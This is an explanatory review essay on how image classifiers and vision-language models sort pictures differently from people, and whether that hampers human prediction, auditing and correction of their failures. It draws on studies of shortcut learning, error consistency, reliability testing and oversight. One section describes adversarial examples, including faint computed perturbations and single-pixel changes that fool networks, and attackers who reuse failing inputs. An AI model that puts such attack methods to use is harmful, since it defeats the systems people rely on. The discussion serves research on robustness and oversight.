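# Why it matters for predictability and oversight that AI vision systems categorize differently from people

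## How machine vision can sort the world differently from people

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" or "truck". Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) reported in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that such programs routinely matched people, and often beat them, on test pictures resembling the ones used in training. The study also found that the programs made mistakes on different pictures than people did, while most of the programs made mistakes on the same pictures as one another. Researchers and engineers now disagree over whether this difference from people makes the programs' failures harder for people to anticipate, audit and correct.

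Newer systems still perform differently from people on visual tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 leading AI models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But when they tried each of the four variants in a question family four times, they got all 16 attempts right for only 85.8% of the families on average. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions came with a picture. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than people on questions about which objects lie near one another, answering 85.6% correctly compared with 71.3% for people. The comparison is rough because the model and the people answered different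 subsets of the questions.

### Learning from labeled pictures

Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) describe in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* as very large collections of simple units joined by connections of variable strength, called weights. A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers that record the color of each pixel. Each layer of units combines the numbers from the layer before, and the last layer produces a score for every category. The network assigns the picture to the category with the highest score.

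At the start of training, the weights are arbitrary and the network's answers are no better than guesses. A training program then feeds in pictures that people have labeled, measures how far the network's scores are from the correct labels, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the gap. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. The best-known collection, ImageNet, supplied 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories for a yearly contest. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's top five guesses. In 2012, a network called AlexNet won with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner. The best networks later got below 1%.

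The labels in this procedure mark which pictures show cats but don't specify what makes something a cat, so the network can learn any cue that goes along with the label. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrated this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by training a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would therefore separate them perfectly: sorting by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. A person would use shape. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its answers were no better than random guesses once the researchers moved the stars and moons around.

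Position was a shortcut here, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. Photographs contain many shortcuts. For example, cows mostly stand on grass, so a network can score well on cows by detecting grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. This kind of difference between the data used to test a system and the data it processes in use is called distribution shift. Standard testing tends to hide the problem, because engineers usually set aside a random part of the original collection as the test set, and the shortcut works as well there as in training. A bigger collection does not necessarily help, since cows stand on grass in most large collections too.

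### Texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known demonstration that people and vision systems rely on different cues. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small filters across a picture; it was the dominant design of the 2010s.) The researchers used style transfer to repaint one object with the surface pattern of another, producing, for instance, the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. They made 1,280 such pictures and asked people and four ImageNet-trained networks to assign each one to one of 16 categories. The people saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, and their instructions favored neither shape nor texture.

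Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. Networks can evidently do well on ImageNet without relying on shape. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain an animal's outline, still had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures. The researchers also repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When they trained a ResNet-50 on these pictures, without changing its design, its share of shape answers rose to 81%.

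Later work has disputed which cues the networks were using. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the repainted pictures included bits of local shape along with the texture, that the texture covered the background as well as the object, and that people in the original study answered by clicking on silhouette icons. They instead removed one cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was smoothed away, but only 28% when the picture was cut into a six-by-six grid and the pieces were shuffled, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% on the shuffled pictures. On this evidence, "texture bias" is probably the wrong name for what the older networks had. There is still a gap between the networks and people, though, and it still depends on training. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern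 recipe kept 62% on the shuffled pictures, and a model trained on images together with text kept 76%, the same as people.

### Models that answer in words

Many current systems are vision-language models. These join a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into numerical codes, to a large language model that takes in those codes together with a question and answers in words. A plain classifier can only choose from the categories fixed in its training, but users of a vision-language model can name the categories in their question or ask for a description with no categories at all. They can also try to tell the model which cue to go by, which is impossible with a plain classifier.

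Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested a range of these models on the repainted pictures in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024). When the models chose from a list, they went by shape between 52.9% and 73.8% of the time, well above ResNet-50 and well below people. Rewording the question could lower the figure to 49% or raise it to 72%.

A larger study, *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, November 2026), suggests that models do not all weigh visual cues the same way. It used seven kinds of picture with conflicting cues and collected ten human answers for each picture. One kind blended the blurry, coarse form of one object with the fine detail of another. People named the coarse object 79.5% of the time, while the four models reported in detail did so between 42.1% and 60.4% of the time. Another kind printed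 the name of one object across a photograph of a different one. People named the photographed object 67.5% of the time, while models in the Qwen3.5 family did so between 29.4% and 96.5% of the time, depending on their size. When told to go by the printed word, the four models complied at least 98.5% of the time, but when told to go by coarse form, they complied only 56.5% to 67.5% of the time. The study tested only models with openly available weights and did not include the strongest commercial systems, so the results may not apply to those.

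### Features, boundaries and errors

Saying that a machine "sees differently" from people can mean any of three things. It may have different internal features, which are the patterns that units inside the network respond to. It may have different category boundaries. A perceptual category is a group of inputs that a person or model treats as the same kind of thing, defined by the cues that decide membership, and its boundary separates all possible pictures that count as "cat", for example, from all those that don't. Finally, the machine may make different errors, mislabeling different pictures than people do.

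A difference between two systems in features, boundaries or errors often doesn't imply a difference in the others. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two procedures that sort a list through very different steps but always produce the same output. Similarly, two networks could have different features and the same boundaries. Boundaries can also differ without any difference in errors. In the stars and moons example, the shape rule and the position rule agree on every picture laid out like the training set, and disagree only when somebody moves the objects.

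Of a vision system's features, category boundaries and errors, an overseer can normally see only the errors, by comparing the system's answers with the correct labels once those are known. Examining features takes special tools, and there are far too many possible pictures to check everywhere a boundary runs. Errors are better evidence that a person and a model differ than that they are alike. If the two consistently fail on different pictures, their boundaries must differ somewhere. But even if they fail on the same pictures, they may be using different cues that happen to fail together.

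### Measuring whether errors coincide

Two accurate observers agree on most pictures whatever their methods, so counting how often they agree is not enough to compare their errors. If each is right 95% of the time, they must agree on at least 90% of the pictures, even if they never get the same picture wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann therefore proposed error consistency, which measures how much more often two observers are both right or both wrong on a picture than their accuracies alone would produce.

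Let $p_h$ be the person's accuracy and $p_m$ the model's. If their errors were independent, both would be right with probability $p_h p_m$ and both wrong with probability $(1 - p_h)(1 - p_m)$, so the agreement to expect by chance is

$$c_{exp} = p_h p_m + (1 - p_h)(1 - p_m).$$

The observed agreement, $c_{obs}$, is the share of pictures that both got right or both got wrong. Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists and doctors already used to compare raters:

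$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}.$$

A value of 1 means the two succeed and fail on exactly the same pictures, 0 means they overlap no more than chance would give, and a negative value means they overlap less than chance would give.

Suppose a person and a model each label 90 of 100 pictures correctly. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they share 6 of their 10 errors, both are wrong on 6 pictures, each is wrong alone on 4, and both are right on the remaining 86. Observed agreement is 0.92, and kappa is 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. If they share only 1 error, each is wrong alone on 9 pictures, observed agreement is 0.82, and kappa is 0. Accuracy is 90% in both cases, but in the second, the person's own sense of which pictures are hard doesn't help predict where the model will fail.

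In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa by imagining that one observer copies the other's success or failure on some pictures and responds independently on the rest. When the two observers are equally accurate, kappa is the share of pictures copied, so a kappa of 0.56 corresponds to copying on 56% of the pictures.

People do not reach a kappa of 1 with each other, so the fair benchmark for calling a model's errors human-like is the error consistency between people, known as the human-human ceiling. On the repainted cat-and-elephant pictures, error consistency was 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. More recent models in *LAION-C* (2025) scored between 0.15 and 0.45 with people on a different set of distorted pictures.

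Kappa has two weaknesses that affect how to read later results. First, it cannot be high when the accuracies are far apart. If the person is right on 90 pictures and the model on 60, kappa can reach only about 0.29, even when the model fails on every picture that the person fails on. Second, it is noisy. In the earlier example of 100 pictures, adding or removing one shared error changes kappa by 0.11. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 pictures the margin of uncertainty spans about 0.2, and they recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer. When they re-analyzed the 2021 comparison of people and programs, the gap between people and machines held up, but many of the reported differences between models did not.

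Kappa also does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person mistakes a blurred cat for a dog and a model mistakes it for a truck, kappa counts this as a shared error. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) therefore pair kappa with misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers choose the same wrong label when both are wrong. This also matters for oversight, because people can readily understand mistaking a cat for a dog but not for a truck.

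### Pictures that fool machines and not people

Adversarial examples show the difference in an extreme form. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered or built to make a model misclassify it. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) describes the usual method as adding a specially computed pattern of changes too faint for people to notice. The model then often gives the wrong label with great confidence. One theory traces this to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the correct label but that a very small change to the image can reverse.

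A natural adversarial image is an unaltered photograph that many models misclassify although people recognize it. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) assembled 7,500 of them under the name ImageNet-A. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 photographs and discarded those that a pair of ResNet-50 networks classified correctly, which left 8,925. They thinned these to 1,452 so that no one type of confusion dominated, then picked out 80 clear ones by hand. A different network, DenseNet-121, classified only about 2% of the full set correctly, while the researchers estimated human accuracy at roughly 90%. The result shows that the failures carry over from one network to another, and a person looking at the photographs would see little reason to expect them. The 2% does not indicate how often such a network fails in ordinary use, because the researchers chose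 the photographs for their difficulty to machines.

### What overseers have to do, and four views of it

Overseeing such a system involves anticipating its failures, auditing it and correcting it. A difference in perception could hamper one of these jobs without affecting the others. Anticipating means predicting where the system will fail. The harder form is case-level prediction, saying whether the system will fail on a particular input rather than how often it fails overall. People making such predictions may fall into belief projection, the assumption that a machine sees and judges an input as they do. Auditing means examining a system's answers or inner workings to find its errors and the cues behind them. An auditor with correct labels can count errors without understanding them. But to discover that a system relies on the grass behind a cow, someone has to think of checking the grass,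 and a cue people cannot see is even harder to think of. Correcting means overriding a wrong answer or changing the system so the error does not recur. Retraining ResNet-50 on repainted pictures, for example, changed which cue it relied on.

There are four main views on how much this difference matters for predictability and oversight. One is that it undermines oversight, because people cannot foresee, recognize or repair failures that follow from categories they do not share. Another is that only measured reliability matters, because overseers can learn what to expect from a failure rate established by testing under stated conditions, without knowing how the system works. A more favorable view is that different errors are an advantage, because a person and a machine that fail on different cases can catch each other's mistakes. Finally, some researchers expect the difference to fade, because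 they think the structure of the world favors human concepts and capable learners will therefore arrive at them anyway.

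## The case that different perception undermines human oversight

People who hold this view mostly accept that modern vision systems are accurate. They worry that the remaining errors fall where nobody is looking for them. No single author sets out the whole argument, but its parts fit together as follows:

1. Overseers cannot check every output, so they have to judge where the system is likely to fail.
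2. They make that judgment from their own sense of which cases are hard.
3. A system that relies on cues people don't use fails in places where that sense gives no warning.
4. Failures therefore reach the world unchecked, audits look in the wrong places, and corrections miss the cue at fault.

Statements 1 to 3 are factual premises, and statement 4 is meant to follow from them.

The idea that overseers go by their own sense of difficulty comes from how people supervise one another. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that casinos rotate their dealers because dealers make mistakes when they do one task too long, and that hospital staff count surgical instruments so that none are left inside a patient. These safeguards work because life experience tells people where others go wrong. People's mistakes cluster around what they don't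 know, become more common when they are tired, and often come with an admission of ignorance. Schneier and Sanders argue that AI mistakes lack these signs. They were writing mainly about the language models of early 2025, but an image classifier can also be confidently wrong about a picture that looks easy to people.

### Failure rates and individual failures

Suppose two systems each label 10,000 images a day and get 1% of them wrong. The fog system mislabels every foggy image and no others. The patternless system mislabels 100 images with no visible pattern, so a person who saw them side by side couldn't say how they differed from the rest. An overseer has time to check 100 images a day.

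With the fog system, the overseer checks the 100 foggy images and catches every failure. With the patternless system, 100 images picked by eye will contain about one failure, and the other 99 get through. To catch half of them, the overseer would have to check about 5,000 images. An overseer who misjudges which images are hard for the system can do even worse. If all the failures are on sharp, well-lit pictures and the overseer checks only blurry ones, they catch none and would have done better choosing at random.

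Knowing that a system fails in fog also lets people do more than check its answers. The operator can switch it off in fog, an auditor can test it on more foggy pictures, and engineers can add foggy pictures to the training data. Nobody can take equivalent steps when a system's failures have no pattern. People know its failure rate, which may be enough to decide whether to use it at all, but they cannot predict which cases it will get wrong, so they do not know when to step in.

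Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, build a research program on this distinction. They imagine six self-driving systems, each with an average success rate of 62.5%. One system's success depends on how winding the road is, another's on how foggy it is, and two more depend on both. No simple rule about bends and fog predicts when the remaining two will succeed. A passenger who knows the route and the weather can judge whether to take one of the four predictable cars today, but can use only the average to judge the other two.

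The paper separates three standards. A provably valid system gives a correct and safe result on every input. A probably valid one does so at some average rate, which could be as high as 99.9%. A predictably valid one lets people anticipate, precisely and reliably, where it will succeed. An unreliable system can still be useful if it is predictably valid, because people can restrict it to conditions where it works.

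For a single image classifier, their measure of unpredictability simplifies to

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}} \ \mathbb{E}\left[S(\hat{p}(i), v)\right].$$

Here $i$ is an image, and $v$ is 1 if the system gets it right and 0 if it gets it wrong. A forecaster $\hat{p}$ estimates the chance of success on that image in advance, and $S$ is a penalty for a poor forecast, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of forecasters considered, and $\mathbb{Q}$ is the best forecaster's average penalty. A forecaster who can see fog gets a penalty of 0 on the fog system. On the patternless system, a forecaster who knows only the failure rate does best by always forecasting 0.99, for an average penalty of 0.0099.

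By this definition, unpredictability depends on the forecaster. A program that measures things people cannot see may predict failures quite well even when people see no pattern in them.

Zhou and colleagues treat predictability as a condition of control, meaning the ability to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behavior at any time. They quote Beck and colleagues (2023), who call predictability "a prerequisite for effective human control of artificial intelligence". In their driving example, keeping a person at the wheel "can even make things worse" if that person can't foresee difficult conditions early enough. They warn that "an uninformed human in the loop" gives a "false sense of security". Presumably the danger is that a company will send the car onto harder roads because somebody is there to take over, even though that person has no good way of knowing when to.

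Zhou and colleagues also argue that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. In one contest for navigation programs, an entry called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much harder to predict, and they suggest that Juohmaru could be the better choice. Even if all three premises are true, somebody who cares only about the number of failures would still pick Sparklemotion, because the choice is partly a value judgment.

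### Errors that people would not make

The third premise, that human intuition gives no warning, gets much of its appeal from individual mistakes that look absurd. Robbins, who studies visual perception, tells general readers in *AI's vision problem* that many vision systems would mistake a hairless Sphynx cat for an elephant because they rely on surface texture. Robbins also imagines a self-driving car approaching a vandalized stop sign. A human driver recognizes the sign from its shape and surroundings, but a system that relies on pixel patterns might group it with billboards and advertisements. Robbins expects such differences in perception to have real consequences "even when an AI system appears highly accurate".

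In 2022, Baeza-Yates and Estévez-Almenzar introduced the term "non-human errors" for mistakes that a person would rarely make. In the lecture slides *The Limitations of Data, ML & Us* (2026), Baeza-Yates also calls them "Unknown Failure Modes" and argues that what models learn is "Not the same as us", so "when they fail, they might surprise us".

In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) distinguish errors people also make, such as mistaking a Siberian husky for a malamute, from non-human errors, such as mistaking a dog for a cat. They blame non-human errors for most fatal cases in autonomous driving, citing a Tesla that did not recognize a white truck against a cloudy sky and an Uber car that did not recognize a woman crossing at night with a bicycle. They give no count to support "most", and a human driver might also miss somebody on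 a dark road.

The share of errors that are non-human can vary widely between tests. In the 2022 work, according to Baeza-Yates, a model that sorted pets into 37 breeds made 241 errors, only 8 of them non-human. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also used 37 breeds, but they tested their network on 18,500 photographs from the web and counted every confusion of a cat with a dog as non-human. By that rule, 1,843 of its 4,280 errors, or 43%, were non-human. Anyone who expected mix-ups between similar breeds because of the earlier test would have been badly prepared for the later one.

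The counting rule is crude. It treats confusing a cat with a dog as a non-human error even if the photograph is too dark for anyone to make out the animal. It also treats confusing a husky with a malamute as human-like even if the network relied on the snow in the background. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates acknowledge that sorting errors by outcome misses differences in how people and models decide. They also applied the rule to skin lesions, counting confusion between malignant and benign lesions as non-human, although they note that people make some of these mistakes too.

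Absurd errors are easy for people to spot, which helps oversight. Anyone who sees a picture of a dog labeled "cat" will notice the mistake. The argument that different perception undermines oversight is therefore strongest where nobody checks each answer, or where a failure produces no answer to check, as when a car does not detect a pedestrian.

### What would defeat the premises

The first premise, that overseers cannot check everything, is false wherever somebody does check every output, as when a doctor looks at every scan that a program has read. But an overseer can look at an output and still miss what is wrong with it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success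 at finding defects varied widely. The study did not involve vision, but it suggests that even an overseer who checks everything has to know what to look for.

Rebutting the second premise requires showing that overseers can rely on something better than their own sense of difficulty. They could use failure records broken down by weather or lighting, the system's own confidence, or an assessor, which is a second program that learns from the system's past successes and failures. Zhou and colleagues describe an assessor for four versions of the language model GPT-3 on a data-formatting task. Rejecting cases with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. They also describe assessors for 15 language models. Given a randomly chosen success and failure, these assessors assigned the success a higher chance of being correct 84% of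 the time on familiar kinds of task and 81% on unfamiliar ones.

The results for images are more mixed. *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) found that a face-matching program's similarity score could help predict its errors and direct people to the ones they had a good chance of correcting. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates built an add-on that uses only a network's scores to flag likely errors, and changes the answer when it predicts a non-human error. On 1,512 pictures of skin lesions, it cut confusions between benign and malignant from 220 to 145. The whole gain came from benign lesions labeled malignant, which fell from 153 to 75. The network's scores did not help the add-on reduce the errors that could kill a patient, malignant lesions labeled benign, which rose from 67 to 70.

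The third premise would fail if a system made most of its errors on pictures that people also find hard, or if people could learn the pattern of its errors from experience, as anyone could with the fog system. Either could happen even if the system relied on different cues from people. Baeza-Yates describes human errors as "noisy" and AI errors as "systematic by design". People can in principle learn to expect a systematic error, provided they can see what the failures have in common.

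Engineers might also change the systems themselves. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes retraining vision models on millions of computer-generated judgments, modeled on human ones, about which of three images is the odd one out. The retrained models agreed with people more often and performed better under distribution shift. These results don't show whether people could also predict the models' failures better.

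Taken literally, the claim that human intuition gives no warning of a model's errors is too strong. In *LAION-C*, recent models' errors overlapped with people's more than expected by chance, so a model is more likely than average to get a picture wrong if a person does. The argument can still be made with the weaker claim that this warning is too weak to guide a limited number of checks.

Even a good warning helps only if people use it. Zhou and colleagues report that human ratings of difficulty predict well which questions a language model will get wrong, but that people make poor use of this when deciding which answers to reject. Belief projection may be part of the reason, since people tend to lose trust in a chatbot after one mistake on a question they find easy. If the same is true of image classifiers, oversight could fail even though the third premise is false.

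The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. They give good reason to think that everyday checking will miss failures, but an auditor who has the correct labels can find them by sampling pictures at random. A random sample of 1,000 pictures would include about 10 of the patternless system's failures, however ordinary they looked. The auditor would still have to work out which cue caused them. In a medical program, for example, the cue could be where a scan came from rather than any sign of disease. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists changing the model, retraining it and altering its data among the ways to intervene. Engineers can try any of these without knowing the cue, but they will struggle to tell whether the new version has stopped using it or merely passes the old tests.

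## The case that measured reliability is enough

People who think measured reliability is enough judge a system by how often it fails in the conditions where people will use it, and whether the alternative would fail more often. They think a system that does well on both counts deserves trust, even if nobody knows which cues it uses and its mistakes look bizarre.

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London responded to critics who wanted doctors to avoid programs that cannot explain their diagnoses. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials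 showed they were wrong. London concluded that careful testing matters more than explanation where knowledge of causes is incomplete.

A year earlier, London had argued in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals overestimate their own skill at diagnosis and prediction, and undervalue statistical methods that often do better. A doctor who overrules a program because its reasoning seems strange may therefore be choosing the less accurate judgment. The comparison with drugs has limits, though, because an aspirin tablet is the same in the pharmacy as it was in the trial, while a vision program may have to work with new cameras and its makers may retrain it every few months.

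Making the same errors as people is also no advantage when those errors kill. Kalra and Paddock noted in their 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, that human error causes more than 90% of US crashes and that alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal ones. A car that missed pedestrians in the dark exactly when human drivers did would have high error consistency with people but would save none of those pedestrians. Familiar errors do have one advantage: because people know where drivers go wrong, they can guard against those errors with street lighting, speed limits and reflective jackets. But this only helps if the remaining errors do less harm than the unfamiliar ones would, which again has to be measured.

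### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for Trust* (2018) gives this view a philosophical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. No person could check every step of a large computation, so believing its result has to be justified in some other way. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

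In Goldman's theory, people don't need evidence that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek, who were writing about computer simulations, do require such evidence and list four sources of it:

- checks of the program against the underlying mathematics and against measurements
- agreement between models built in different ways
- the record of earlier successes and failures
- expert judgment

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the theory to medical AI. They argue that using a second program to explain an AI system's answers can't settle whether to trust the system, because people then need a reason to trust the explanations.

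Computational reliabilism requires both a low failure rate and a test that measures the right thing. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. The network scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to any accepted knowledge about them.

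The theory may not settle whom to believe when a doctor and a program disagree. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), comparing their reliability at different levels can give different results. For instance, a program might beat the average doctor across all patients but do worse than a specialist on one rare disease.

### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose a system has the same probability $p$ of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that brings this chance down to 5%:

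$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The calculation uses no information about how the system works. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would then require about 4,700 trials.

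Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance that the cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. Human driving would lead to about three deaths over that distance, which is why a record of none would be informative. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. (The US rate in 2024 was 1.20, which lowers the distance to about 250 million miles.)

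Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% below the human one, a test of 5 billion miles would have only an even chance of demonstrating the difference. A test with an 80% chance would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Common failures are far easier to measure. The fleet could show in a month that it has no more than the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, by driving 1.6 million miles without a crash. Reliability is therefore easy to establish by measurement for a classifier that sorts holiday photographs, but this may be impossible to do in advance where failures are rare and deadly. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release.

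Good reasons to trust a car before testing starts can reduce the test distance needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a statistical method that combines this prior confidence with the test results, which could make the amount of testing feasible. The record of the previous software version could supply prior confidence, but the same work considers this probably infeasible for learned components, because people can't explain the models well enough. Developers also update their cars during road testing, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out, and strictly speaking, each update could restart the count of distance driven.

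### Conditions that the test did not sample

The 3/n bound holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, state that the probability of choosing a given test case must equal the probability of meeting it in real use.

Suppose a classifier passes all 3,000 trials in a test, 30 of which use foggy pictures. Those 30 trials show only that its failure rate in fog is probably below about 10%. If the operator then moves the system to a coast where half the pictures are foggy, it could fail on nearly 5% of all pictures, almost 50 times the maximum failure rate that the full test seemed to establish.

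Durán suspects that something similar happened to Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. Despite its reported success in the United States, only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark matched or came close to the local doctors' judgment. The American results did not settle how the program would do elsewhere, although disagreeing with local doctors does not prove it wrong. Roads are an even harder case. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) argue that nobody can fully specify such an open environment in advance, and that it also changes over time.

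Defenders of measured reliability reply that people should use a system only where they have tested it. London compares this to approving a drug for particular illnesses, and wants developers to look for the conditions in which accuracy breaks down and to keep auditing the system after release. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) discusses a program that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The evidence reviewed in the paper supports using the program for that task, but using it to guide treatment in a particular clinic would require further evidence.

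Monitoring can catch changes that the original test missed. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), an experiment on credit-risk data, intervening only when the model's condition called for it kept reliability steadier than constant retraining and cost much less. But monitoring depends on learning the right answers in time. A lender finds out within months or years who has defaulted, while a missed tumor may not be found until it is too late to treat. Restricting a system to tested conditions has a similar weakness, because somebody has to notice when the conditions change. Fog or a move to a new hospital is easy to notice, but a change in the image that people can't see is hard to detect.

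### Attackers who look for the worst case

A failure rate describes inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, but an attacker searches for inputs that fail. A classifier that fails on one picture in a million has a 99.7% chance of making no errors on 3,000 random pictures, yet an attacker who finds one failing picture can submit it repeatedly. Such pictures may not be hard to make, since Rueß and Burton note that changing a single pixel can fool some networks.

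Testers can attack the system themselves and count how often they succeed. This is worth doing, but it measures resistance only to the methods they tried, and the result can't be assumed to hold for an attacker with a new one. Restricting access gives better protection. A hospital program that accepts pictures only from the hospital's own scanner is much harder to attack than an image filter on a website where anyone can upload a file. Monitoring can limit the damage after a first successful attack. Staged deployment helps less, because an attacker can wait until the system is widely used. An average failure rate is therefore a poor basis for trust where attackers have both a motive and access.

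### Failures that arrive together

The bound also assumes that trials are independent, which is false if failures depend on the same hidden cue. Suppose a program is tested on 3,000 scans, 50 from each of 60 hospitals. It relies on a mark that most hospitals' scanners leave on the image, and it fails on every scan without the mark. The program will get either all or none of a hospital's 50 scans right, so the test effectively has only 60 independent trials. If it makes no errors, the test shows only that it would fail at fewer than about 5% of hospitals.

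Salako and Zhao model this problem with two unknowns, the overall chance of failure and the chance that one failure directly follows another. If the second is higher than the first, failures cluster. They calculate the least confidence that a tester could justify after a run of trials without failures, given some initial suspicion of clustering. In one example, the tester starts 75% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, and wants to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. Trials without failures raise the tester's confidence at first but eventually lower it, because a very long run of them starts to suggest that the test cases were too easy or that the tester was missing failures.

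If the software might contain no faults, confidence levels off instead of falling. For a tester who is initially 70% sure there are no faults and sees a 10% chance of clustering, the formula caps confidence at about 87.5%, however long the testing lasts. These figures assume the most pessimistic starting beliefs that fit what the tester knows, so they are a warning about what clean tests can prove, not an estimate of how often real systems fail.

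Testers can respond by counting hospitals, cities or camera types instead of pictures. Operators can also release a system in stages, so that a shared failure reaches only a few sites at first. Clustering even helps here, since a hospital where every scan comes back wrong will probably notice sooner than one with an occasional error. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, along with regulations designed to change as evidence comes in. Larger fleets gather that evidence quickly. Driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour, 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about 46 days. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, already reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over the same distance. But the public bears the risk while the measuring goes on, and sending an update to every car at once removes the protection of a staged release.

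### Deciding which conditions to test

Durán and Formanek hold that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, other things being equal. People can tell fairly well which situations are similar for an espresso machine, but two pictures that look alike to a person may differ in the cue that decides an image classifier's answer.

Mukundan and colleagues advise evaluators to test for plausible shortcuts, but evaluators can only test for those they think of, such as identifying a cow by the grass behind it. Even Durán and Jongsma, who argue that transparency is not enough to justify trust, say it is necessary for establishing that a black-box program is reliable.

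London discusses a case where knowing the cue made a difference. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. The asthma patients did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care could have sent these patients home. London replies that the network was right about who dies under standard care, and that the mistake would be using it for a decision nobody had tested it on. That seems correct, but people noticed the mismatch because they learned how the network treated asthma. A test on past patients would have scored its low risk ratings for asthma patients as accurate.

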